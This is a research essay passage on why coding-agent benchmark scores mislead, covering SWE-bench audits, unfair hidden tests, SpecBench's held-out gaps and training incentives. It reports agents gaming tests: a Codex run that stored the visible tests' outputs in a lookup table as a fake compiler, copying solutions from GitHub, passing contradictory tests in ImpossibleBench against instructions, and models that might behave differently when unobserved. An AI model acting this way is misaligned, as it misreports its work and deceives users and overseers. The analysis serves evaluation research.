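A competent author working from the specification would clearly have included the missing test for Navidrome, because the description mentions the column and the project already had tests that needed it. It is much less clear that such an author would have included the missing test for the imported cookie, where the fault lies in a combination of two features that the tests cover separately.

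Yao and colleagues provide some evidence on how often the missing tests could have been foreseen. On the same three benchmarks, they had an agent write extra tests from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution, without seeing any submissions. These tests caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected. An existing method that also strengthens suites in advance caught 9.9%. Both figures are measured against TestJack's own audit, and a careful human might write better tests than either method. Still, most of these faults were found only when an agent examined actual submissions. Blaming the tests for all of them means expecting test writers to predict mistakes that depend on each program's internal workings.

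A missing test explains why a grader accepted a wrong program, but it may not explain why the agent wrote one. Adding the test can show why only if the agent gets another attempt. The agent might then write a correct program, find another wrong one that passes, or fail to produce anything that passes. Only the first outcome would show that better tests were enough.

Qi and colleagues ran this experiment on GenProg. They corrected the grading software, added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and ran it again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, GenProg produced no patches, so better tests had stopped the false passes but had not led to any correct repairs. The researchers suggest that the limited set of edits GenProg can make contained no correct patch for these bugs, or that its search couldn't find one.

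Coding agents are far more capable, so the result may not carry over to them. But it sometimes might, since extra visible tests widened the gap on the C compiler task. Yao and colleagues ran their new tests only on finished submissions and did not have the agents revise their work. In the Navidrome case, the reference solution creates the missing column with one line of code. An agent that could write the rest of the feature would almost certainly have added that line once a test failed without it.

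## Tests that demand what the specification never said

Some tests check for details that the task description never mentions. This makes both failures and passes harder to interpret, because a program that follows the description can still fail, and an agent can pass by guessing the details or remembering the original code.

### Tests written for a single change

The tasks in SWE-bench and its successors come from old bug reports and feature requests, called issues. The accepted fix for each issue comes from a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually includes new tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives only the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The agent's changes must then pass two groups of tests that it never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and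 pass once the accepted fix is in place. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

Whoever wrote the new tests knew what the fix looked like. The tests only had to check that one change, so they could call its functions by name and compare results with its exact output.

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs. Someone filed an issue asking for the diagrams to use type hints, notes in the code about the kind of value a variable holds. The accepted fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. An agent that produces correct diagrams but gives the function a different name gets an import error before any test runs.

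A pull request can also do more than the issue describes. One in SymPy fixed three issues with the same function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

### OpenAI's two audits

Developers screened SWE-bench Verified for these faults in 2024 but missed many. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for functionality missing from the description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

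OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, which is still a lot given that the best model at the time failed only 19%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, need a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An equally good programmer who had never seen the later versions would probably have failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

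It then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents that could run the tests and read the project's code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and together judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The faults were mostly of four kinds:

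- overly strict tests, which insist on details that the description leaves open
- underspecified descriptions, which omit requirements that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer
- misleading descriptions, which contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour
- low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete solution pass

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, the most direct source of false passes. The agents placed roughly 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in that category, and the engineers placed roughly 69 (9.4%).

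One task with a misleading description asks for a function that writes table-of-contents entries in Markdown, a simple text format. The description specifies the spacing down to the character and gives examples. Here is one of them beside the line that the hidden test requires, with ␣ marking each leading space:

```
Description:   ␣| Chapter 1 | 1
Hidden test:  ␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1
```

An agent fails this task if it copies the example exactly. It can pass only by breaking an explicit instruction, so every program that passes violates the specification.

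The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The agents' review found only 531 tasks intact. Even if the top model solved all of those and all 30 low-coverage tasks, it must also have passed 26 tasks whose faults should make correct programs fail. The engineers' figures put that number at 36. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, since a model that guesses between two sensible choices will pass half the time when the test accepts only one. Others may come from copied solutions. While preparing a repaired version of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that a leading model had copied the accepted solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks.

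OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. The company now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### Counting the missing names

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge each task individually. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, automated part of that work with a program that reads the tests without running them. It looks for three kinds of detail that a solution may have to match exactly: names (such as those of functions and constants), paths (the locations of files and modules) and literals (fixed values such as the text of an error message). It then checks whether an agent could find each detail in the task description or infer it. On held-out material, 89.2% of the problems it flagged were real, and it found 92.9% of the real ones.

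Ding ran this audit on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description didn't give and an agent couldn't infer. The count excludes literals, such as the "0-0-0" that the Django date test required.

Across 35 published runs, the parts of a project that contained such a test failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Those parts might also have been harder for other reasons, but a second experiment suggests the missing names are the more likely cause. When Ding left a single hidden name out of the reference solution, the tests for that part of the project no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Tests that don't compile can't run, so an agent that guesses one name wrong also gets no credit for the requirements it did meet.

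Even so, removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the agents, presumably because nearly all of them failed on the same names. A company choosing between two agents could therefore use the leaderboard largely unchanged. Scores within individual projects shifted, though, and the faulty tests favoured agents that reproduced the original developers' names. The failure rate isn't a reliable measure of how often agents fail to meet a specification, since it includes failures caused by the faulty tests.

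In four other benchmarks, the share of affected tasks depended on how the builders had made the tasks. A third or more were affected in benchmarks whose task descriptions came from release notes or language model summaries, and almost none in benchmarks whose builders had screened the tasks or written them to go with their tests.

Purpose-built tests can still be too strict. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair it. Two of the researchers examined 50 failed repairs and judged 3 of them legitimate. In one task, the repair correctly rejected a login token that it couldn't verify, but it reported a different error from the one the test required. Because the sample is so small, the true share of failed repairs that are legitimate could be from 2% to 16%.

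### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro using AI agents and 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks. They discarded 89 tasks, repaired 391 of the other 642, and released the revised set in October 2026.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
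| Description gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Together these make up 66% of the original benchmark, but that figure overstates how many tasks were unfair. In 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Unstated requirements were the main fault in 141 tasks, or 19%.

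One of those tasks was to make Vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application whose name the scanner can't read, stored in a folder called "Sample.app", and passes only if the scanner reports "Sample". The description required agents to preserve names exactly, apart from trimming spaces, and some of them reported "Sample.app". After the description was repaired to specify the folder's name without ".app", all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

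The engineers' rule was that a description must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the solution achieves it. They never changed a test to match a description. They discarded a task if a test depended on how the original developer happened to write the code, because explaining that requirement would have given away the answer. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a program from the new description. Dan and colleagues kept a repair only if this program passed the hidden tests.

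On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solves 87.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the new version drops many faulty tasks and cuts off the internet, and models have also improved. Individual tasks show the effect of the repairs more clearly. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, every agent tried on the old version had failed 18. All the leading systems now solve 15.

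Repairing the grading software also helped. In the old version, 44 runs by two models failed because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also changed, which stopped the grader from installing its tests. One of these runs had correctly solved a task on configuration settings, and the repaired grader passed its code unchanged.

### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

It is fair to hide tests from an agent as long as the specification determines the results they expect. For the function that removes duplicates and sorts, the test on 6, 8, 1 can be hidden because anyone who has read the specification can work out that the answer is 1, 6, 8. But it is unfair to hide the requirement that the error message be exactly "Input must be a list", because even a careful and skilled programmer could not infer that wording.

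A reference solution can't show whether a test demands something the specification never said, because it will pass any test modelled on it, however arbitrary. The reference program in SpecBench, for instance, shows that every held-out test can be passed, but a test could still depend on an unstated detail. To rule that out, Zhao and colleagues have to rely on their separate claim that the held-out tests add no requirements.

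But programmers rarely get complete instructions, and competent ones fill the gaps by studying the surrounding code. If a project reports every invalid date in the same way, nobody should have to specify that a new kind of invalid date should be reported that way too. An agent that overlooks such a convention has made a real mistake, and a benchmark that states every convention can't detect it.

Several of the audits allow for this. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project so that they could separate gaps that nearby code would fill from requirements that were missing. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three AI models judged whether each of 4,404 specifications would give a competent engineer all the public behaviour needed to pass the hidden tests. The benchmark includes only the specifications that all three judged sufficient. For 575 of these, every blind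 attempt had failed, so a task isn't necessarily unfair just because every agent fails it. However, the models had seen the hidden tests, which can easily make an incomplete specification look sufficient.

Some unstated requirements do little harm. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up software to run in a working environment, found 63 graded behaviours that its specifications didn't state. A common one was that the software must stay up and healthy for a fixed period, which most engineers would take for granted. Removing the unstated checks that agents failed would not have changed which tasks counted as solved.

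The argument from conventions is much weaker for the other cases. Nothing in Pylint's code would lead an engineer to the name `get_annotation`, and Ding's 25 milestones already exclude names an agent could infer. In the Django date example, the surrounding code even suggests a different answer from the one the test requires. The Markdown and Vuls tasks penalised agents for following instructions.

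It is harder to say how many of the 119 repaired tasks with unstated requirements were unfair, because once the description states a requirement, agents will meet it whether they previously couldn't have known about it or had overlooked it. Giving the original descriptions to competent engineers would help separate these cases, but the engineers who checked the repairs in SWE-Bench Pro V2 worked only from the edited descriptions.

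Agents may also notice a convention and ignore it. Yao and colleagues point out that test-based scores give no credit for untested behaviour, and that the software around an agent often includes instructions to change as little as possible. An agent that leaves out an implied requirement may therefore have understood it.

Benchmark builders try to give agents the details they can't infer, without giving away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes a way to choose which names to reveal, focusing on those through which the tests and the program interact. *FeatureArc* gives agents a contract describing the program's interface and scans for names that the tests use but the specifications omit. Its builders still had to drop five tasks whose tests required unspecified behaviour. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish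 the hidden requirements its tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### What happens to the count of false passes

A faulty test causes different errors depending on whether the agent can see it. If the two-space Markdown test is hidden, an agent that follows the description fails despite writing a correct program. If the test is visible, the agent may notice the conflict and add the second space, and the program then passes even though it no longer matches the description. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark, deliberately creates such conflicts to see which agents follow the tests over the specification. A user might well prefer that an agent report the contradiction, but an automatic grader gives no credit for that.

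Unfair hidden tests also inflate the held-out gap. Suppose an agent passes all its visible tests and 80 of 100 held-out ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. If 12 of the 20 failures come from tests of unstated details, only 8 show that the program violates its specification. Without those 12 tests, the gap would be about 9 points. Researchers who treat every held-out failure as a sign of reward hacking would blame the agent for flaws in the benchmark.

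False fails can raise the share of passes that are false. Imagine 100 submissions, of which 70 satisfy the specification. The tests wrongly reject 20 of these and wrongly accept 10 of the other 30. The score is 60%, and 10 of the 60 passes (17%) are false. If better descriptions eliminate the false fails, the score rises to 80% and the share of false passes falls to 12.5%, although the tests still accept the same 10 wrong programs. Since 70% of the submissions satisfy the specification, the score has gone from 10 points too low to 10 points too high.

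Something similar could have happened in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Its builders discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little, but they strengthened the tests of only one task, by adding one check. A score of 99.4% therefore shows that agents can pass nearly all of its tests once the descriptions are adequate, but not that 99.4% of the programs do everything the descriptions require.

On the original benchmark, Yao and colleagues overturned 29.2% of the passes they audited, while Dan and colleagues listed weak tests as the main fault in only 34 of 731 tasks, or 4.7%. The first figure is a percentage of submissions and the second is a percentage of tasks. The audits also used different evidence. Yao and colleagues examined only submissions that had passed, whereas OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro drew partly on records of failed attempts, and one of the two AI audits for V2 looked specifically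 at why runs had failed. Audits that start from failures are good at finding correct programs that the tests reject, but they have no failure to investigate when a wrong program passes.

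## The case for capability: agents that cannot build the whole system

Better tests lead to better code only if the agent can write a program that passes them. GenProg couldn't, so strengthening its tests left it with no repairs. Coding agents may face a similar limit on large projects. They might be able to write each part of a system, and so pass tests that check the parts separately, but not be able to design a system whose parts work together.

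The main evidence for this comes from SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026.

### Thirty systems with two test suites each

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, the agent must write a complete program. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, to 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. Other tasks include a spreadsheet, a web server and emulators for old games consoles. The agent starts with the specification, some placeholder code and an average of 59 visible tests. Another 93 tests, on average, stay hidden.

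As in the database task, visible tests check features one at a time and held-out tests combine them. In symbols, the held-out gap of a program *c* is

Δ(*c*) = s_val(*c*) − s_test(*c*)

where s_val is the program's pass rate on the visible tests and s_test its pass rate on the held-out ones.

An outer program called the agents repeatedly, and each call produced a new version of the code. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which version to develop next. The Linear strategy always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also follows a single line of versions, but keeps the one with the best visible score so far. AIDE grows a tree of versions and branches from the most promising one.

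The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs with three agents. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode used several other models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

### A database built in separate pieces

The most common serious fault appears clearly in the task of building a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard query language. In SQL, JOIN matches rows from two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Suppose one table lists three employees, Ana and Ben in department 1 and Cal in department 2, and another gives the departments' names, Sales and Legal. This query asks which departments have more than one employee:

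```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

The right answer is Sales, with a count of 2.

Agents often wrote a separate piece of code, or handler, for each kind of query. The JOIN handler could match two tables, and the GROUP BY handler could group the rows of one table, so both passed their visible tests. In a query that uses both, the GROUP BY handler has to find a column that came from the join. It looks for `departments.name` among the columns of `employees`, doesn't find it, and fails.

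A sound design avoids this by having every step produce a table and a list of its columns. The grouping code can then work on any table, whether or not it came from a join. To adopt this design, an agent that has written separate handlers has to change how all of them represent a table, rather than add another handler.

Zhao and colleagues call this fault "feature isolation." One database with separate handlers passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

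Ordinary mistakes in individual features would not produce a gap that large. If each of three features works 98% of the time, independently of the others, a query that needs all three works 94% of the time. That figure would fall to 35% only if each feature worked about 70% of the time, and the visible tests would have caught that. Most of the failures must come from how the features interact, or from behaviour that the visible tests don't cover.

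### Larger programs and stronger models

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

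One explanation is that the number of possible interactions between features grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 40 form 780. An agent can write a handler for each of 40 features separately, but it needs a good overall design to make all 780 pairs work.

However, program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Large tasks also have fewer tests relative to their size. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long tasks average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. The agents therefore had much less guidance on the tasks that were hardest to build, and weak tests would explain the trend about as well as limited ability would.

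The comparison between models is better evidence for limited ability. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. They scored about the same as the weaker models on the visible tests but much better on the held-out tests. Every model worked from the same specifications and visible tests, so the quality of the tests can't explain the differences between them.

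MMLU is a crude way to rank coding agents because it doesn't require writing programs, and Zhao and colleagues themselves call it a coarse proxy. The models also ran in different harnesses, which may explain some of the difference.

Claude Code doesn't fit the capability explanation neatly. It had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies, even though Opus 4.6 was one of the stronger models in the study. The same model did much better on Anthropic's C compiler, but it had two weeks and nearly $20,000 for that project, while the Claude Code runs in SpecBench averaged about an hour and a half and $3 each. At least for compilers, the model could build most of the system when it had two weeks and a person chose the tests, but not in the short SpecBench runs.

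### The compiler that looked up its answers

Codex wrote the 2,900-line "compiler" made of memorised test inputs. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, which was already installed on the machine, and stored each program's output in a table beside a fingerprint of the program. When given a program to compile, the "compiler" computed the program's fingerprint, looked it up in the table, and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, a gap of 97 points.

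Inability and gaming are hard to separate here. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It may have turned to the table because it couldn't get the rest of the compiler to work. A model able to write a complete compiler within its budget would have had less reason to cheat, though it might have cheated anyway to save effort.

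AIDE's search strategy also contributed, because it chose between the two programs by their visible scores and so kept the table and dropped the compiler. Someone who needed to compile programs outside the visible tests would have chosen the compiler.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs into genuine solutions, feature isolation, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. Only a small share were exploits. Many more programs failed because their parts didn't work together (feature isolation) or because they mishandled unusual inputs. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more feature isolation. If most false passes came from deliberate cheating, we would expect many more tables of answers.

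### More attempts, then more tests

More attempts didn't close the gap, as they should have if the agents had merely stopped too early. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps persisted and often grew. Changing the strategy didn't reliably help either. For Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out score and Autoresearch the largest gap, but for OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap.

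This doesn't settle whether the agents lacked ability, because each new attempt ran against the same visible tests. An agent that already passes them all gets no sign that its JOIN code and GROUP BY code don't work together.

Zhao and colleagues therefore gave agents that sign. They compared three sets of visible tests and kept the held-out suite the same:

- the usual tests of single features
- those tests plus some that combine features
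- those tests plus combined ones about as hard as the held-out tests

On the SQL database, adding combined tests cut the gap from its usual 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

They conclude that richer tests help when an agent has the ability and lacks only the signal. On the other tasks, they think the combinations are hard to implement. A compiler's parts depend closely on one another, so an agent that changes its code to satisfy one test can easily break something else.

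For the SQL database, this result counts against limited ability as the main cause. The agents could build a database that handled combined queries, and mostly did so once they saw tests for them. One could reply that a better programmer wouldn't have needed the tests, since the specification already required the combinations. But that is a different kind of limit, and a few extra tests make up for it. The measurement is rough because SpecBench has only 11 held-out tests for this task. Each is worth about nine points, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tests.

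The tasks where the gap barely moved are harder to interpret than they look. An agent might build a database that answers every single-feature query and half of the combined ones. With 40 single-feature visible tests, it scores 100% on the visible suite and 50% on the held-out suite, a gap of 50 points. If 40 combined tests are added to the visible suite and the agent can't improve its program, its visible score drops to 75% and the gap shrinks to 25 points.

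If the new tests count towards the visible score, inability alone should make the gap shrink. An unchanged gap would mean that agents pass the combined visible tests but fail similar held-out ones, which looks more like fitting programs to the visible tests than inability. The reading that Zhao and colleagues prefer works best if the visible score still covers only the original tests, because an unchanged gap then means that the held-out score didn't improve.

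The compiler result avoids this ambiguity if the visible scores were already near the maximum, as they were on most tasks. In that case, the visible scores could hardly have risen, so the held-out scores must have fallen, which means the agents wrote worse compilers when they had more tests to satisfy. But the gap on this task ranged from 0 to 99 points across runs, so a few more programs like the lookup table could account for much of the change.

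### One number for two kinds of failure

The separate SQL handlers produce a large gap through poor design, and the table of stored answers produces one through cheating. Zhao and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this distinction. They define any positive gap as reward hacking, but they also write that feature isolation is not deliberate and emerges when agents work on one test at a time.

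A small gap can also be misleading, because a program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero. The half-finished compiler that AIDE rejected had a gap of 10 points, smaller than the 14.5 points of Anthropic's much better compiler.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, also notes that scores on visible and hidden cases can differ because the hidden cases are harder, because they are scored differently, or because of random variation. It therefore compares the agents' drop in score on hidden cases with that of a fixed reference design. In a task on designing concrete buildings, the agents' scores dropped by 0.107 more on the benchmark's reward scale than those of the best-known designs. About half of this extra drop was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

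The same correction would change nothing in SpecBench, because the reference programs pass every test and so have no gap. Finding out whether one suite is harder than the other would require imperfect programs written without trying to game the tests, such as those that human programmers write from the same specification in limited time. If those programs also had gaps of around 45 points, the agents' gaps would be little evidence of gaming.

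Reading the code distinguishes the two kinds of failure more directly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by hard-coding test answers or editing the test files. A language model judging the agents' work was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

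### Failures without any visible tests

Another way to rule out gaming of the visible tests is to remove them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents only a description of the required behaviour and some examples. It has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages, in which agents extend their own programs. None of the 15 agents tested completed a whole problem.

A later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes the main models from SpecBench and newer ones. It reports how often each model passed a stage's core tests, all of that stage's tests, and all the tests for that stage and every earlier one.

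| Model | Core tests | All tests for the stage | This stage and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1% | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |

The newer models do better on every measure, but the difference between the first two columns has hardly changed. It is 34 and 46 points for the older models and 38 to 45 for the newer ones. Even GPT-6 Astra's 16.3% is 32 stages, fewer than one per problem.

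The agents saw none of the tests, so this isn't a held-out gap, and some difference is inevitable because passing every test is harder than passing a few. The failures still matter because the agents had no visible tests to cheat on, yet they got the core behaviour right far more often than the whole system. Limited ability explains that well, although a habit of stopping once the main examples work would produce much the same results.

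Agents are also not very good at writing the tests that would reveal such faults. *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) had agents write test suites from the specifications of 165 open-source applications. It ran the suites on mutants, each a copy of an application with one requirement deliberately broken. Even the best agents' suites detected fewer than 60% of the mutants, and they often lacked the relevant combinations of inputs. When agents wrote the applications from the same specifications, their programs passed 82% of the reference tests. If an agent tends to overlook combinations of inputs, its own tests will not make up for a visible suite that also leaves them out.

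### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Progress has been fast on some long tasks. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from Replit, whose customers build software by describing it to an agent. Models build 17 web products through 241 feature requests. Another agent then tests each finished product in a browser, and the product counts as working only if it passes every test plan. Across three releases of one model family, the share of working products rose from 3% to 53% on the eight products that Replit has made public, while the cost of each build fell by more than half.

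The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the test plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Occasional errors are enough to explain the gap, because they add up across test plans, as they do across DeepSWE's many requirements. Each product has 32 test plans on average, and a build with an independent 98% chance of passing each one would pass all 32 only 52% of the time.

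In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, O'Connell (2026) reports that AI can reimplement entire programs without access to the original source code. Together with Replit's results, this rules out the simplest version of the capability argument, that agents can write parts of a program but never the whole.

Agents still struggle with other work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, build or extend AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. The builder could check its work on two example cases, and the finished agent was then tested on six held-out ones. In 11 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the last score on the example cases was at least 90 out of 100, but the average score on the held-out cases was 9.9.

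Part of this gap comes from the design of the tests, because two examples are very few and the held-out cases deliberately cover requirements that the examples leave out. But more examples didn't reliably help. Wang, Qian and colleagues varied the number of examples on two tasks, with three attempts for each number. Going from none to two raised the held-out scores by about 30 points. Going from two to four left one task's score unchanged and lowered the other's from 33.5 to 15.2.

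Better evidence for a real limit comes from the tasks in which models extended an existing agent. In eight of ten attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, feedback on the visible cases identified a requirement that the program violated, and the finished program still violated it on the held-out cases. Missing feedback can't explain those eight failures. Many of the agents that models built from scratch also failed in a way that a cheating model would have no reason to choose, since 58% of their held-out runs produced no valid result, mostly because they crashed or ran out of time.

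But "cannot" is too strong for some of these failures. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same extension to a tutoring program three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. It was able to do the job well, but not reliably. A company could get around this kind of limit by building several versions, if its tests were good enough to pick out the best one.

Greater ability may not reduce deliberate cheating either. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that reward hacking was far more common in newer models than in older ones on two versions of SWE-bench, although GPT models did not show the same increase.

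## The case for training: agents that aim at the grade

Limited ability may explain why Codex couldn't finish its C compiler, but not why it then wrote a table of stored answers. It could have kept the unfinished compiler and reported which parts didn't work. Researchers who blame training say that agents rarely do this because developers have rewarded them for passing tests, and reporting a failure honestly doesn't help them pass.

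### How rewarding passes strengthens shortcuts

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually have it imitate examples of good work. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. For coding tasks, the score is often 1 if the code passes a test suite and 0 if it fails.

A simplified example shows how training can make a shortcut more common. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at a hard task, and the shortcut always passes, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, 100 shortcuts and 1,980 honest attempts pass, so shortcuts make up 4.8% of the passes. If developers train the model to imitate its passing attempts, it will take the shortcut about 4.8% of the time.

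In general, let *q* be the share of attempts that use the shortcut, *s* the chance that a shortcut passes, and *h* the chance that an honest attempt passes. Each round of training multiplies the odds of a shortcut by *s*/*h*:

q_new / (1 − q_new) = (s / h) × q / (1 − q)

| Rounds of training | Shortcuts if honest attempts pass 20% of the time | Shortcuts if honest attempts pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
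| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 1.5% |

Real training methods are more complicated, and honest attempts also improve during training, which slows the spread of shortcuts. But the same forces apply. Shortcuts spread fastest on tasks the model usually fails. Training can't reinforce a shortcut the model never tries. An attempt that ends with "these tests contradict the specification" scores 0, the same as a broken program, so training makes such reports rarer.

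The argument also applies to subtler faults. If leaving out an untested requirement makes an agent slightly more likely to pass the tests, as with the C compiler's error checks, training will favour leaving it out. But experiments on training have mostly studied cruder shortcuts, so there is much less evidence for this part of the argument.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

None of this requires the model to know what a reward is. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it; either can occur without the other.

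| | Reward-seeking | Not reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | A model sees that it could store the test answers, concludes that this would score higher, and does it | A boat in a racing game learns to spin in circles collecting points, with no concept of a reward |
| **No reward hacking** | A model sees that it could store the test answers, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and writes a real program | A model solves the task as intended without thinking about its score |

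A reward-seeker that expects a good grader is hard to detect, because it writes correct code and passes held-out tests. Meinke worries that it will behave differently once it thinks that nobody is checking or that the check is easy to fool. Stricter grading would deter such a model, at least while it expects to be graded, but might do less to stop a model that cheats out of habit, without considering the grader.

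### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks on which an agent has to choose between the tests and the specification. They altered tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, so a test might require 5 where the specification requires 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added the altered one, so the same input had to give both 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered suite that the reference solution or the unmodified code passed.

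Agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Any pass was therefore a violation. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off version and 54% of the conflicting one. On the conflicting version, o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. Agents cheated much less on the shorter problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off version.

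Limited ability is a poor explanation for these passes. When the tested models could see the original SWE-bench tests, they passed 83% of the tasks on average. They could usually write the program the specification described, and on the altered tasks they only had to do the same and let the bad test fail.

Some of the one-off passes may be innocent, since an agent that finds one odd test might conclude that the description is wrong and the test is right. This can't explain passes on the conflicting version, where no consistent program satisfies both tests. Agents that edited the tests may have thought they were correcting a mistake, but they had been told not to edit them.

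The setup also pressured agents to pass, since after a failed submission they received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So GPT-5 could usually tell that something was wrong, as the training explanation requires. But the original setup was part of the cause, because it gave agents no way to report the problem and stop.

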